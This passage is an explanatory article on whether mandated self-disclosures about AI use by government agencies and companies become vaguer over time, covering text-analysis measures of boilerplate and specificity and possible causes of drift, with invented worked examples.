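# Do mandated AI self-disclosures drift toward boilerplate over time?

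## What disclosures are required, and what is boilerplate?

Governments increasingly require public agencies and companies to publish accounts of how they use artificial intelligence (AI) or manage its risks. Such an account is a *self-disclosure*, or self-report, because the organisation that builds or runs the AI system also writes the account. Anyone who uses it to check the organisation is an *overseer*. Regulators, auditors and legislators are overseers with formal powers, while researchers and journalists often have little besides the document.

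The usual case for self-disclosure is that an organisation knows its own systems far better than the state does. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law on the most advanced AI models in these terms. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. This works only if the disclosures contain something to verify. But an organisation can try to meet its duty with *boilerplate*, text so general that it could appear unchanged in another organisation's disclosure. Critics of mandatory disclosure have long worried that organisations slide toward such text over the years as the writing becomes routine.

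### Four kinds of self-disclosure

A *transparency statement* is a short public document in which a government agency describes its overall use of AI. Australia requires one from most national departments and agencies outside defence and intelligence. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, agencies write for the general public and classify their uses of AI by broad type, but they need not list individual systems. The requirement comes from government policy rather than statute and took effect on 28 February 2025.

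An *algorithm register* is a more granular form of disclosure, a public database with one entry for each algorithm or AI system that government bodies use. Britain's version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, has been in use since early 2022. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), ministers announced in February 2024 that it would become mandatory, and a phased roll-out across departments began the next month. The requirement covers only tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or that deal directly with the public, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. The Dutch register held 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Dutch government's *Dashboard* (2026). Hermiq's *Dutch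 Algoritmeregister*, a software vendor's guide, describes publication as cabinet policy since 2022 for "impactful" algorithms, with a statutory duty still being developed.

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish *frontier safety frameworks*, policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks such as help with biological weapons. These were voluntary at first. The earliest dates to September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had done so by December 2025. California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*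 (2026) records.

Company reports are the oldest of the four types of disclosure, and the duty behind them does not mention AI. American public companies must discuss the material factors that make an investment in them risky. A 2005 amendment extended that duty to annual and quarterly reports, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. British companies must describe their principal risks in the annual report under the Companies Act 2006. Companies include AI when they judge it to be one of those risks. The American duty may shrink. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was considering narrower requirements that would let companies concentrate on risks distinctive to their business.

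| Kind | Who writes it | Main readers | Voluntary or binding? | When the duty began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency statement | A government agency, on all its AI use | The public, legislators, researchers | Binding by government policy (Australia) | 28 February 2025 |
| Algorithm register | The public body that uses the tool, one entry per tool | The public, auditors, journalists | UK: binding by policy on central government, recommended elsewhere. Netherlands: cabinet policy | UK: phased in from March 2024. Netherlands: 2022 |
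| Frontier safety framework | The developer of the models | Regulators, evaluators, other developers | Voluntary at first; now binding on large developers in California | 1 January 2026 (first voluntary framework: September 2023) |
| AI risk section in a company report | A listed company | Investors, regulators, researchers | Binding for material or principal risks, with no separate duty for AI | US: 2005 for annual reports. UK: under the Companies Act 2006 |

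### Boilerplate and specificity

*Specificity* is the extent to which a text names particular systems, numbers, thresholds, people or actions that someone could check. Suppose an agency uses a machine-learning model to screen claims for housing benefit. The following invented descriptions of the practice are all compatible with the same facts.

| Level | The agency's sentence | What an overseer could check |
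|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "We use AI responsibly to improve our services, with human oversight as appropriate." | Almost nothing |
| Partly specific | "We use machine learning to help select benefit claims for further checks, and staff review the results." | That the tool exists, and that staff have some part in its use |
| Specific | "Our model scores every housing-benefit claim from 0 to 1, and claims above 0.8 (4% of claims in 2025) go to a caseworker, who must record a reason before stopping any payment." | The threshold, the share of claims, and whether each stopped payment has a reason on file |

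A museum or a tax office could print the boilerplate version unchanged. It also contains *discretionary language*, wording such as "may" or "as appropriate" that leaves the discloser free not to act. An agency that never reviewed any claims could say that review had not been appropriate. In a real example that METR reproduces, the framework of the AI company xAI introduces thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize".

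The partly specific version is harder to judge. It tells readers where in its work the agency uses AI, but "further checks" could mean a phone call or a suspended payment, and a review could take an hour or a few seconds. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to grade passages about AI in the annual reports of British listed companies on a similar scale: boilerplate, moderate and substantive. A passage about risk counts as substantive only if it describes both a specific mechanism of harm and a concrete response by the company. More than three quarters of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk were graded moderate, and only about a tenth boilerplate, so counting only pure boilerplate would miss most of the thin text.

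Their test for boilerplate is whether the text "could appear in any company's annual report unchanged". American securities law has long used the same idea. Its rule on risk factors, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), discourages but does not forbid listing "risks that could apply generically to any registrant".

Applying the test takes some judgment because the result depends on the comparison group. The partly specific sentence about benefit claims is distinctive compared with a museum's statement, but it might fit every other benefits agency. A specific statement can also be wrong or leave out what matters. The 4% figure could be incorrect, and an agency could name every member of its AI committee but omit the system that stops people's payments. Jaworski and Sutton say the most fundamental limit of their data is that disclosure is not the same as exposure, since a company that writes about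 AI risk in detail may simply face more scrutiny than one that writes nothing.

Three further terms describe how disclosures change. *Drift* is a change in the content of disclosures over successive versions or reporting years. If the benefits agency published the specific sentence in 2025 and replaced it with the partly specific one in 2027, its disclosure drifted toward boilerplate. The reverse change would also be drift, but an improvement. *Dilution* is growth in the amount of disclosure without matching growth in its specific content. The agency would dilute its disclosure if it kept its sentence about the 0.8 threshold but surrounded it with ten new pages on its commitment to responsible innovation, which would make the sentence harder to find. According to the National Law Review, the SEC has made a similar complaint about prospectuses, blaming generic risks for part of the growing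 length of risk sections. *Convergence* is growing similarity between different organisations' disclosures, in format, wording or the practices they describe.

### Silence, early vagueness and drift

An organisation may publish nothing, publish something vague from the start, or publish something useful and then let it decay. Complaints about empty disclosure often treat these three failures as one, although they have different causes and need different evidence.

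Missing disclosures are the easiest to count. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched agencies' websites in November 2025 and found 101 statements, but could find none for 72 bodies that were required to publish one. In October 2024, the Dutch audit office found that only 5% of the government AI systems it had identified were in the national register (DutchNews.nl, 2024). A missing statement doesn't always mean that a body is evading its duty. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency admits that it failed to reach a few bodies, including the Australian Accounting Standards Board, until almost a month after their duty had begun. *AI transparency in practice*, an evaluation of Australian agencies' compliance, concludes that even published statements are harder to find than they should be. In a company report,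 saying nothing about AI may be correct, since the duty covers only risks that matter to that company.

Pan and colleagues found that Australian agencies in social services routinely state that a human oversees the AI or makes the final decision. The agencies generally do not explain how that oversight works, such as what the reviewer looks at or how often staff intervene. This is good evidence that the statements started out vague. It cannot show that they became vaguer, because the researchers had only one version of each statement, less than a year after the first ones were due.

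An overseer needs at least two versions of a disclosure to show that it became vaguer, but organisations commonly overwrite the old page when they post a new one. Even with saved copies, changes can be hard to interpret. A public tracker has followed the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Artificial Intelligence transparency statement* since November 2025 and had logged four changes by May 2026, but that count alone is not enough to tell whether the statement got better or worse. The statement cites version 2.0 of the national AI policy, which took effect on 15 December 2025 according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), so some of the rewriting probably followed the new policy rather than a change in the department's candour.

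These problems call for different remedies. Enforcement can get disclosures from agencies that have published none. A more specific template may help when disclosures were vague from the start, because no question required the agency to give a number. If disclosures become vaguer under an unchanged template, that suggests a different cause, perhaps legal caution or declining attention from readers, and adding more questions could dilute the disclosures.

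### When disclosures grow alike

Similarity between disclosures is sometimes a symptom of boilerplate. If ten agencies adopt the same sentence about responsible AI and appropriate oversight, a reader learns no more from all ten than from one.

Disclosures can share a format and still be informative. If every benefits agency had to report the share of claims that its model flags and the share of flagged claims that staff clear, the ten entries would look nearly identical, but the numbers would be worth comparing. Because METR sorted twelve frontier AI policies under nine common headings, it could report that all twelve describe safeguards on deploying a model, while only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add protections. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none. A shared outline makes such gaps visible. It may also spread good practice, since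 a company can see what its rivals have promised and the public can ask why it has not promised the same. METR also stresses that the policies differ a good deal under the shared headings.

Identical wording can be harmless, as with the heading of the agriculture department's statement, which the tracker's maintainers mark as text shared with nine other agencies. Agencies may also use the same wording because their practices are the same. Several small Australian bodies run on a larger department's computer systems, and Pan and colleagues found that many agencies list the same product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a main use of AI. Two agencies with the same tool and the same safeguards could truthfully publish the same specific paragraph. Overseers should worry about identical text when the agencies' practices differ, but they can seldom tell from the text alone whether that is the case.

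### What an overseer needs from a disclosure

Overseers read disclosures for four purposes, and a disclosure is *informative* to the extent that it serves them.

One use of a disclosure is to predict conduct. A claimant's adviser can tell from the specific sentence about benefit claims that a caseworker will see a claim that scores 0.85, and that nobody will stop the payment without recording a reason. Discretionary language such as "as appropriate" doesn't allow such predictions, because any future act is consistent with it.

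Overseers also compare organisations. METR hopes its index of frontier policies, *Published company policies*, will allow "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". To be comparable, organisations have to answer the same questions in the same units. A detailed account that follows its own outline may be excellent for studying one agency but nearly useless for ranking it against others.

A specific disclosure also helps an overseer detect change. If the agency raises its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, fewer claims will reach a caseworker, and anyone who has both versions of the specific sentence can see it. The boilerplate sentence would stay the same after that change, and even if the agency replaced the model or dismissed every caseworker. A *change log*, a published list of what changed between two versions and why, saves the overseer from having to work out the difference. SB 53 imposes a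 related duty in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Finally, overseers look for breaches, so they need statements that facts could contradict. If the benefits agency has promised to record a reason for every stopped payment, an auditor can show a breach by finding a payment stopped without one, but the auditor could not test a promise to use AI responsibly. California's law also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about compliance with their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The force of that prohibition depends on how much the framework commits the developer to, and the prohibition itself gives the developer's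 lawyers a reason to prefer statements that can't be proven false.

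## How is loss of information measured?

A reader can compare two versions of a disclosure and judge which is more useful to an overseer. That works for a single agency, but not for tens of thousands of company reports, and careful readers may disagree. Accounting researchers have therefore developed measures that a computer can calculate. These measures estimate information indirectly, by counting features of the text, such as repeated wording or named facts, that tend to go with information or with its absence.

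### Similarity between two texts

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, scored how far the management discussion in a company's annual report departs from the previous year's. Their score is based on *cosine similarity*, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. The researcher lists every word found in either text and counts its occurrences in each, so that word *i* has a count *aᵢ* in the first text and *bᵢ* in the second. Then:

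similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Duplicating a text in full doesn't change its score. Word order makes no difference either, so "staff check the model" and "the model checks staff" count as identical once the software removes grammatical endings.

Researchers have to decide which words to count. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014) dropped words such as "the" and "and", and kept only words that appear in a business dictionary. They report that Brown and Tucker gave very common words less weight. Brown and Tucker also corrected for length, because a longer document is more likely to contain any given word and so tends to be more similar to other documents.

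The same formula can measure change, by comparing a disclosure with its previous version, or convergence, by comparing it with other organisations' disclosures. Lang and Stice-Lawrence calculated each company's median similarity to 30 companies of about the same size in the same industry. They called the result comparability and treated it as desirable.

### Phrases that everyone uses

To measure boilerplate separately, Lang and Stice-Lawrence searched for four-word phrases. They flagged sentences containing a phrase that occurs in at least 60% of a country's annual reports. They then excluded sentences with a phrase found in more than 80% of the reports, because those phrases were mostly regulatory text or harmless connectives such as "as a result of". What remains gives the score:

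boilerplate share = words in flagged sentences ÷ all words in the report

This rule would flag phrases found in 61 to 80 of the 101 Australian transparency statements that Pan and colleagues collected. If 95 statements contained "responsible use of AI", which comes from the title of the national policy, the upper limit would rightly exclude it. But the limit would also exclude an empty sentence that 90 agencies had copied from one another. The method hardly works for small groups. A phrase would be flagged only if it appeared in eight or nine of the twelve frontier safety frameworks that METR compared.

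Boilerplate percentages from different studies are not comparable, because both the documents and the definitions of boilerplate differ. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) counts phrases shared by at least 75% of companies in a given year. Its median American annual report was 29% boilerplate, while the average in the earlier study of non-American reports was 7%. Because the 2017 paper identifies common phrases afresh each year, a company's boilerplate share can also rise when other companies start using the same phrases, even if its own text has not changed.

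Dyer and colleagues measure repetition in two ways. *Stickiness* is the share of a report's words that are in sentences reusing at least eight consecutive words from the same company's previous report. *Redundancy* is the share that are in sentences repeated word for word elsewhere in the same report, so it roughly indicates dilution.

### Names and figures per word

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured specificity, the opposite of boilerplate. It used software that recognises names in text to count seven kinds of item: people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates.

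specificity = number of such items ÷ total number of words

One of their examples, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", has two items in nine words and scores 0.22. The vaguer "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" scores zero.

To test the measure, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate the specificity of 95 risk sections, and compared the 94 ratings they received with the software's scores. The correlation was 0.51, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. When the documents were divided into five groups by software score, the average rating fell steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. The measure can therefore rank large groups of documents, but it is a weak guide to any single one.

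The seven categories also fit AI disclosures imperfectly. They leave out plain numbers, so if a benefits agency said it reviews claims scoring above 0.8, the threshold would not count. Dyer and colleagues' second ratio would count it, because it measures informative numbers per thousand words, excluding dates and section numbers. Irrelevant names, however, raise the score. "The Digital Transformation Agency's policy took effect on 15 December 2025" has two items in eleven words, for a high score of 0.18, but readers of an agency's transparency statement would learn nothing from it about that agency's AI.

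### Readability

The *Flesch-Kincaid grade* estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Pan and colleagues found that Australia's statements had a median reading grade of 14.16, which is college level and almost the same as for a sample of mobile-app privacy policies. Accounting researchers more often use the *Gunning Fog index*, which is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables.

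Both formulas measure how hard a text is to read. Lang and Stice-Lawrence warn that the Fog index mixes the complexity of the writing with the complexity of the business, since a company that starts to explain its financial hedging will need longer words. An agency that starts to explain how its model works would also need longer words.

### A worked example

The following statements are invented. The benefits agency describes its fraud model in three successive years, and a museum describes its use of AI in two.

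| Discloser and year | Statement | Specificity | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency, 2025 | "Our fraud model flags 4% of housing claims, and caseworkers in Leeds will review each one before they stop payment." | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 | 9.3 |
| Benefits agency, 2026 | "Our fraud model flags 12% of housing claims, and caseworkers in Leeds will review each one before they stop payment." | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 | 9.3 |
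| Benefits agency, 2027 | "Our fraud model flags some housing claims, and caseworkers in Leeds may review each one before they stop payment." | 1 ÷ 19 = 0.05 | 8.0 |
| Museum, 2025 | "We are committed to responsible AI and ensure appropriate human oversight of every tool that may support our important work." | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 | 14.0 |
| Museum, 2026 | "Our staff adopt new technology thoughtfully and apply suitable safeguards where needed, so people can trust how we use it." | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 | 11.1 |

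None of these statements repeats a word, so the similarity formula simplifies to the number of words two statements share, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths.

| Pair | Shared words | Similarity | What an overseer learns from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency, 2025 and 2026 | 19 | 19 ÷ √(20 × 20) = 0.95 | The model now flags three times the share of claims |
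| Benefits agency, 2026 and 2027 | 17 | 17 ÷ √(20 × 19) = 0.87 | The figure and the promise of review have gone |
| Museum, 2025 and 2026 | 3 | 3 ÷ √(20 × 20) = 0.15 | Nothing |
| Benefits agency and museum, 2026 | 2 | 2 ÷ √(20 × 20) = 0.10 | Only the agency has said anything that someone could check |

The agency's first two statements are nearly identical, but the one change between them is important. A stricter cleaning rule, such as Lang and Stice-Lawrence's dictionary rule, would hide that change by removing the percentages, which would make the similarity exactly 1. The stickiness measure would classify the whole 2026 sentence as recycled. The museum has rewritten almost all of its statement, but it still contains no information that an overseer could use.

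The 2027 statement loses the most information, yet it is still very similar to the previous year's. Its reading grade improves from 9.3 to 8.0 because vague words are often short. Its specificity score correctly falls by half, but only because the percentage is missing. Changing "will" to "may" does not affect that score.

Similarity also doesn't show whether a change added or removed information. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) describes an edit by the medical company Baxter. Its 2008 annual report warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. The 2009 report changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". By the formula above, the two full sentences have a similarity of 0.87, the same as the benefits agency's last two statements, although Baxter strengthened a warning and the agency withdrew a promise.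 The added words contain no name, date or amount, so specificity would not rise either. A little over two months after filing the 2009 report, Baxter agreed with American regulators to recall the pump.

### Grading by people and by language models

People can tell a stronger warning from a weaker promise, and a *rubric* makes their judgements repeatable. The researcher writes questions, such as whether the disclosure states who checks the system's results, and describes what earns each mark. Several raters then grade each text independently. On a question about human review, the benefits agency might earn two points for "will review each one" and one for "may review each one", while the museum might earn none for "appropriate human oversight". Some rubrics use a single three-level scale, while one for frontier safety frameworks has 65 criteria.

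The result depends largely on whether the questions are about which topics a statement mentions or how it treats them. Pan and colleagues sorted 2,923 sentences from the Australian statements into ten categories, including monitoring measures and compliance with regulations. This method is good for finding gaps in coverage, but it would not detect the benefits agency's weaker commitment in 2027, because a sentence saying that caseworkers may review claims is still about monitoring.

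Raters sometimes agree by luck, so researchers commonly report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two raters who agree on 85% of their judgements, when chance alone would produce 50%, have a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

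A researcher can have a language model apply a rubric to thousands of documents, giving a mark and a reason for each, and then compare a sample of its marks with a person's. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5 award each statement up to four points for plain language, then asked one experienced researcher to mark ten randomly chosen cases. Kappa between the model and the researcher was 0.70, which they describe as substantial agreement. But ten cases are too few to estimate kappa precisely, and a single researcher could also be wrong. Jaworski and Sutton tested their model on 474 passages, but they also used only one annotator, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed on them.

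Changes in a rater's standards distort measurements of drift more than occasional random errors do. If a researcher grades the 2025 statements with one model and the 2027 statements with a stricter successor, the change of model will produce an apparent decline. Human raters can also become harsher or more lenient over months of work. Researchers can address both problems by grading all the versions together, in random order, with the same model and instructions or the same people.

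A rubric also needs room for scores to fall. GPT-5 gave none of the 101 Australian statements a point for simple words, so their scores on that criterion could not fall. The museum's specificity was zero, so it could not fall either.

### From "will" to "may"

Many of the most consequential edits replace a commitment with discretionary language. Counting "will" and "may" in each version to detect these edits can easily mislead, because "will" doesn't always signal a commitment and "may" doesn't always signal discretion. "The model may make errors" is a candid warning, "staff may not enter personal data" is a prohibition, and "AI will transform our work" makes no commitment.

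Matching individual commitments between versions is more reliable. The researcher first lists every sentence in the older version that binds the organisation to an action, whether through "will", "must" or a plain statement of what staff do. The researcher then looks for each commitment's counterpart in the newer version and records whether the organisation kept, strengthened, weakened or deleted it. New commitments go on a separate list.

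weakening rate = commitments weakened or deleted ÷ commitments in the older version

Suppose a developer's safety framework contains 20 commitments that use "will". In the next version, the developer keeps 16, changes three to "may", deletes one and adds five. The count of "will" rises from 20 to 21, but four of the original 20 commitments were weakened or deleted, a weakening rate of 20%. Whether the five additions make up for the four losses depends on their content.

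### What can be mistaken for drift

High similarity from year to year could mean that an organisation copies its old text without thinking, or that nothing has changed. To distinguish the two, Brown and Tucker compared companies' edits with their economic changes. They reasoned that a discussion is potentially uninformative if it barely changes after significant economic changes at the company, and found that companies with larger economic changes revised their text more. For an AI disclosure, the relevant changes would be a new model, a different threshold or fewer human reviewers.

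Averages can also fall because the group of disclosers has changed. Suppose ten large agencies publish statements with an average specificity of 0.06, and the next year ten small agencies join them with an average of 0.02. The overall average drops to 0.04 even if the original ten have not changed a word. This can happen wherever a duty spreads in stages or compliance improves slowly. The number of companies in Jaworski and Sutton's data rose from 739 in 2020 to 1,032 in 2024, then fell to 884 in 2025. Dyer and colleagues checked for this problem by repeating their analysis on a constant set of American companies, and the trends persisted.

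Ratios such as specificity can fall either because facts were removed or because words were added. Adding 180 words with no names or figures to the benefits agency's 2026 sentence would cut its specificity from 0.10 to 0.01, even though every fact would remain. Researchers should report the number of specific items as well as the ratio.

Measuring readers' reactions instead of analyzing the text can understate how much information a disclosure contains, because readers can be inattentive. Brown and Tucker found that share prices reacted less and less to revisions of the management discussion, and took this as a sign that the discussion had become less useful. Cohen and colleagues also found no immediate reaction to changes in annual reports, but the changes predicted companies' later earnings and share prices, which suggests that investors were missing information in the reports.

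Official verdicts are also biased. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined how American judges and the SEC assess companies' risk sections. Judges were less likely to find a section inadequate if it was long and unspecific, and the SEC was less likely to criticise one that used the industry's standard wording. If researchers treated the absence of criticism as proof of quality, they would rate some of the vaguest texts highly. The study treats unspecific language and standardised language as separate attributes. The museum's 2026 statement illustrates the difference, since it contains no facts but might not share any common phrase with another agency's statement.

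### A design that would identify drift

A convincing study would follow the same organisations from their first disclosure onward. An organisation that stops publishing should stay in the study as a missing disclosure, since dropping it would make the remaining group look better. The basic result is then the average change within organisations:

drift = average of (later score − earlier score) for each organisation

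The researchers would need an archive of every version of each disclosure, including unannounced edits. Automatically copying each web page about once a week would catch most of these edits. They would also have to record when the government or regulator changed the template, because new questions can alter every disclosure at once. If a change applies to only some organisations, the rest can serve as a comparison group. Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared companies in this way, using those that had to adopt international accounting standards in 2005 and those that did not.

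The rubric should stay fixed, with example answers for every mark, and at least two raters should grade each text without knowing its year or author. Dates, version numbers and the names of AI products can reveal when a text was written, but deleting them would remove some of the specific content the raters are supposed to grade. Replacing them with neutral placeholders such as "[date]" or "[product]" avoids both problems. Automated measures can also help check the raters' grades and find passages that deserve a closer look.

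Finally, the researchers need independent evidence of what the organisation did, perhaps from audits, purchasing records, system logs or interviews. This is the hardest part for outsiders, but without it they can misinterpret a disclosure even if they grade its text perfectly.

| | The practice stayed the same | The practice changed |
|---|---|---|
| The text stayed the same | Stable disclosure | Out-of-date disclosure |
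| The text changed but is as specific as before | Rewording, or an error | Informative update |
| The text became less specific | Drift toward boilerplate | Unclear without more detail |

The benefits agency's 2026 statement is an informative update if the model began to flag 12% of claims. Its 2027 statement could belong in either column of the bottom row. If caseworkers still review every flagged claim, the agency has made an accurate disclosure vaguer. If they have stopped reviewing some of them, "may review" is more accurate, and the missing reviews should worry an overseer more than the vaguer wording.

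## Why would a self-report become vague?

In 2027 the invented benefits agency dropped a figure and changed "will review" to "may review". An agency could have many reasons for such an edit. Some, such as fear of lawsuits, apply as soon as disclosure is required, so they explain a vague first disclosure but cause drift only if they grow stronger. Others, such as the convenience of copying last year's text, begin with the second version. Each reason should also leave its own pattern of edits, which researchers could use to tell them apart.

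### Liability and secrecy

A specific statement gives opponents something to disprove, in court as well as in an audit.

Truthful detail can also be dangerous because it may expose a breach of another law. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data. A developer that lists copyrighted books helps their authors sue. The penalty for disclosing too little is at most $2,500 per violation, so a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. In its AB 2013 statement, Google concedes only that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material, which would be true of almost any large dataset.

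Vague wording is not always safer. *Vague Lies*, by Drugov and Troya Martinez, models a seller who advises customers about a complex product such as insurance. In the model, less precise advice makes the seller harder to convict of misleading customers, but raises the expected fine if the seller is convicted. Companies can also be sued over risks they failed to mention, which encourages them to add text. American judges have been less likely to fault long, unspecific risk sections, so fear of liability can lead companies to dilute their disclosures as well as delete material from them.

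Liability can cause drift only if organisations come to see more legal risk than they did at first. This could happen if a court ruled against a competitor, or if a new law punished developers for breaching their own safety frameworks. Edits should then cluster after the event and affect the promises and figures that a plaintiff could use, but not the names of committee members.

Organisations may also be vague to protect secrets. xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing among other things that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and gives competitors "a roadmap". A benefits agency might fear that fraudsters will adjust their claims to score just under a published threshold of 0.8. If secrecy is the real reason, an organisation should be vague about technical details such as data and thresholds but still explain fully who is responsible. It should also be willing to publish some of the technical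 details a few years late, since many of them lose their value to rivals as they age.

These objections can shape a legal requirement before anyone writes a disclosure. According to Shen and colleagues, California's legislators responded to criticism of AB 2013 by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and later accepted general ranges for the number of data points, so a company that gives a range complies fully.

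### Reuse and shared drafting

Last year's text is the easiest to publish because lawyers and managers have already approved it. A new sentence may need comments from the team that runs the system, and somebody has to settle any disagreement. An official with a deadline will often keep the old sentence.

A self-report becomes vaguer when an editor who is tired of updating a figure, or once forgot to, replaces it with "some", which never goes out of date. Copying alone does not make the text vaguer. If the agency reprints "4% of housing claims" every year, the sentence stays specific but may become false. Overseers should therefore look for long runs of unchanged text, interrupted by edits that remove dates, percentages and product names. A new template or author will probably break this pattern.

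Organisations' statements could become more alike if consultants or language models draft them. A consultant with ten clients can sell them all the same paragraphs, and may know little about how their systems work. A language model that receives only the template and last year's statement has no new facts to add, so it will tend to fill the space with common phrases. But if staff also give the model the system's logs and audit results, it could make a specific statement easier to write. A sudden rise in similarity among organisations that share a consultant or a drafting tool would point to shared drafting as the cause.

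### Imitation and symbolic compliance

Organisations also copy one another without sharing a drafter. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) describe three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike even as they try to change. In the *coercive* process, governments and other powerful bodies impose similar demands. In the *mimetic* process, organisations that are unsure what to do imitate others. In the *normative* process, members of a profession learn the same methods and carry them from one employer to the next.

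Few officials know what a good AI transparency statement looks like, which leaves plenty of room for imitation. The safest model is one that a respected agency has already published without trouble. But a museum that copies from the benefits agency's statement can't reuse details such as the 4% figure or the caseworkers in Leeds. It can copy only the sentences that would be true of both organizations, so imitation spreads general text more easily than specific text. If imitation is the cause, statements should become most similar where the duty is ambiguous, and later statements should resemble those of prominent early publishers.

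Beckert (2010) argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that sociologists have focused too much on convergence and neglected cases where institutions grow apart. The first statements under AB 2013 did differ. Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's were brief and vague, while Anthropic's gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Even Anthropic's was not specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. However, these are first versions, and DiMaggio and Powell's theory is about what happens as a field matures.

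A related theory about the purpose of compliance comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, discusses two of her articles on how American employers responded to civil rights law. Employers at first responded in many ways, and the responses that spread were those that symbolized effort, whether or not they reduced discrimination. In Edelman's account, courts then came to accept structures such as internal grievance procedures as evidence of fair treatment, so overseers helped make symbolic compliance sufficient.

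Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a similar argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot examine an organisation's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling that work, and the organisation learns to produce evidence of good systems. An AI disclosure shaped this way would include more and more about committees, policies and training courses without adding as much about results. The benefits agency might describe its new AI ethics board at length but never report how often caseworkers overrule the model.

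### Readers who do not reward detail

Most people affected by an AI system will never read its disclosure. Shen and colleagues compare the problem to American home loans, where 50 disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers, and suggest writing instead for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret disclosures for others. Expert readers may also stop paying attention. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2025), investors who gain by anticipating each other's judgements can rationally ignore a complicated disclosure if they expect the others to ignore it.

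A reader's limited attention affects which facts a report includes as well as how many. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows many facts about a product and a buyer who can absorb only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts.

Disclosures may get more attention when the duty to publish them is new than they do later. If attention affects how detailed they are, they should become vaguer as it falls and more specific again when a legislator or reporter starts asking questions. Disclosures that professionals read regularly should stay more detailed than those nobody reads.

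### The case for staying specific

Several forces can keep self-reports from becoming vague. An agency that had no figures in its first year may start collecting them, and its staff can learn which questions readers ask. Reputation can also sustain quality. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect to earn future profits from it. A developer that hopes to win government contracts has a similar reason to keep its disclosures credible, if customers eventually find out whether they were true. Comparison with more forthcoming peers adds pressure to disclose more.

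The most ambitious argument for optimism is the *unravelling* result, which holds that even organisations with bad news will disclose it if they cannot lie and readers are sceptical. Milgrom (1981) set out this result, as did Grossman (1981) in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Suppose five agencies review 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the claims their models flag. Each agency knows its own rate and wants overseers to believe the rate is as high as possible. It can publish the true figure or write "we review claims as appropriate". Overseers know the five rates but not which agency has which, and they assume that any agency that gives the vague statement has the average rate of all the agencies that give it.

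| Step | Rates of the agencies that are still vague | What overseers assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 50% | The agencies at 90% and 70% |
| 2 | 50%, 30%, 10% | 30% | The agency at 50% |
| 3 | 30%, 10% | 20% | The agency at 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | Nobody |

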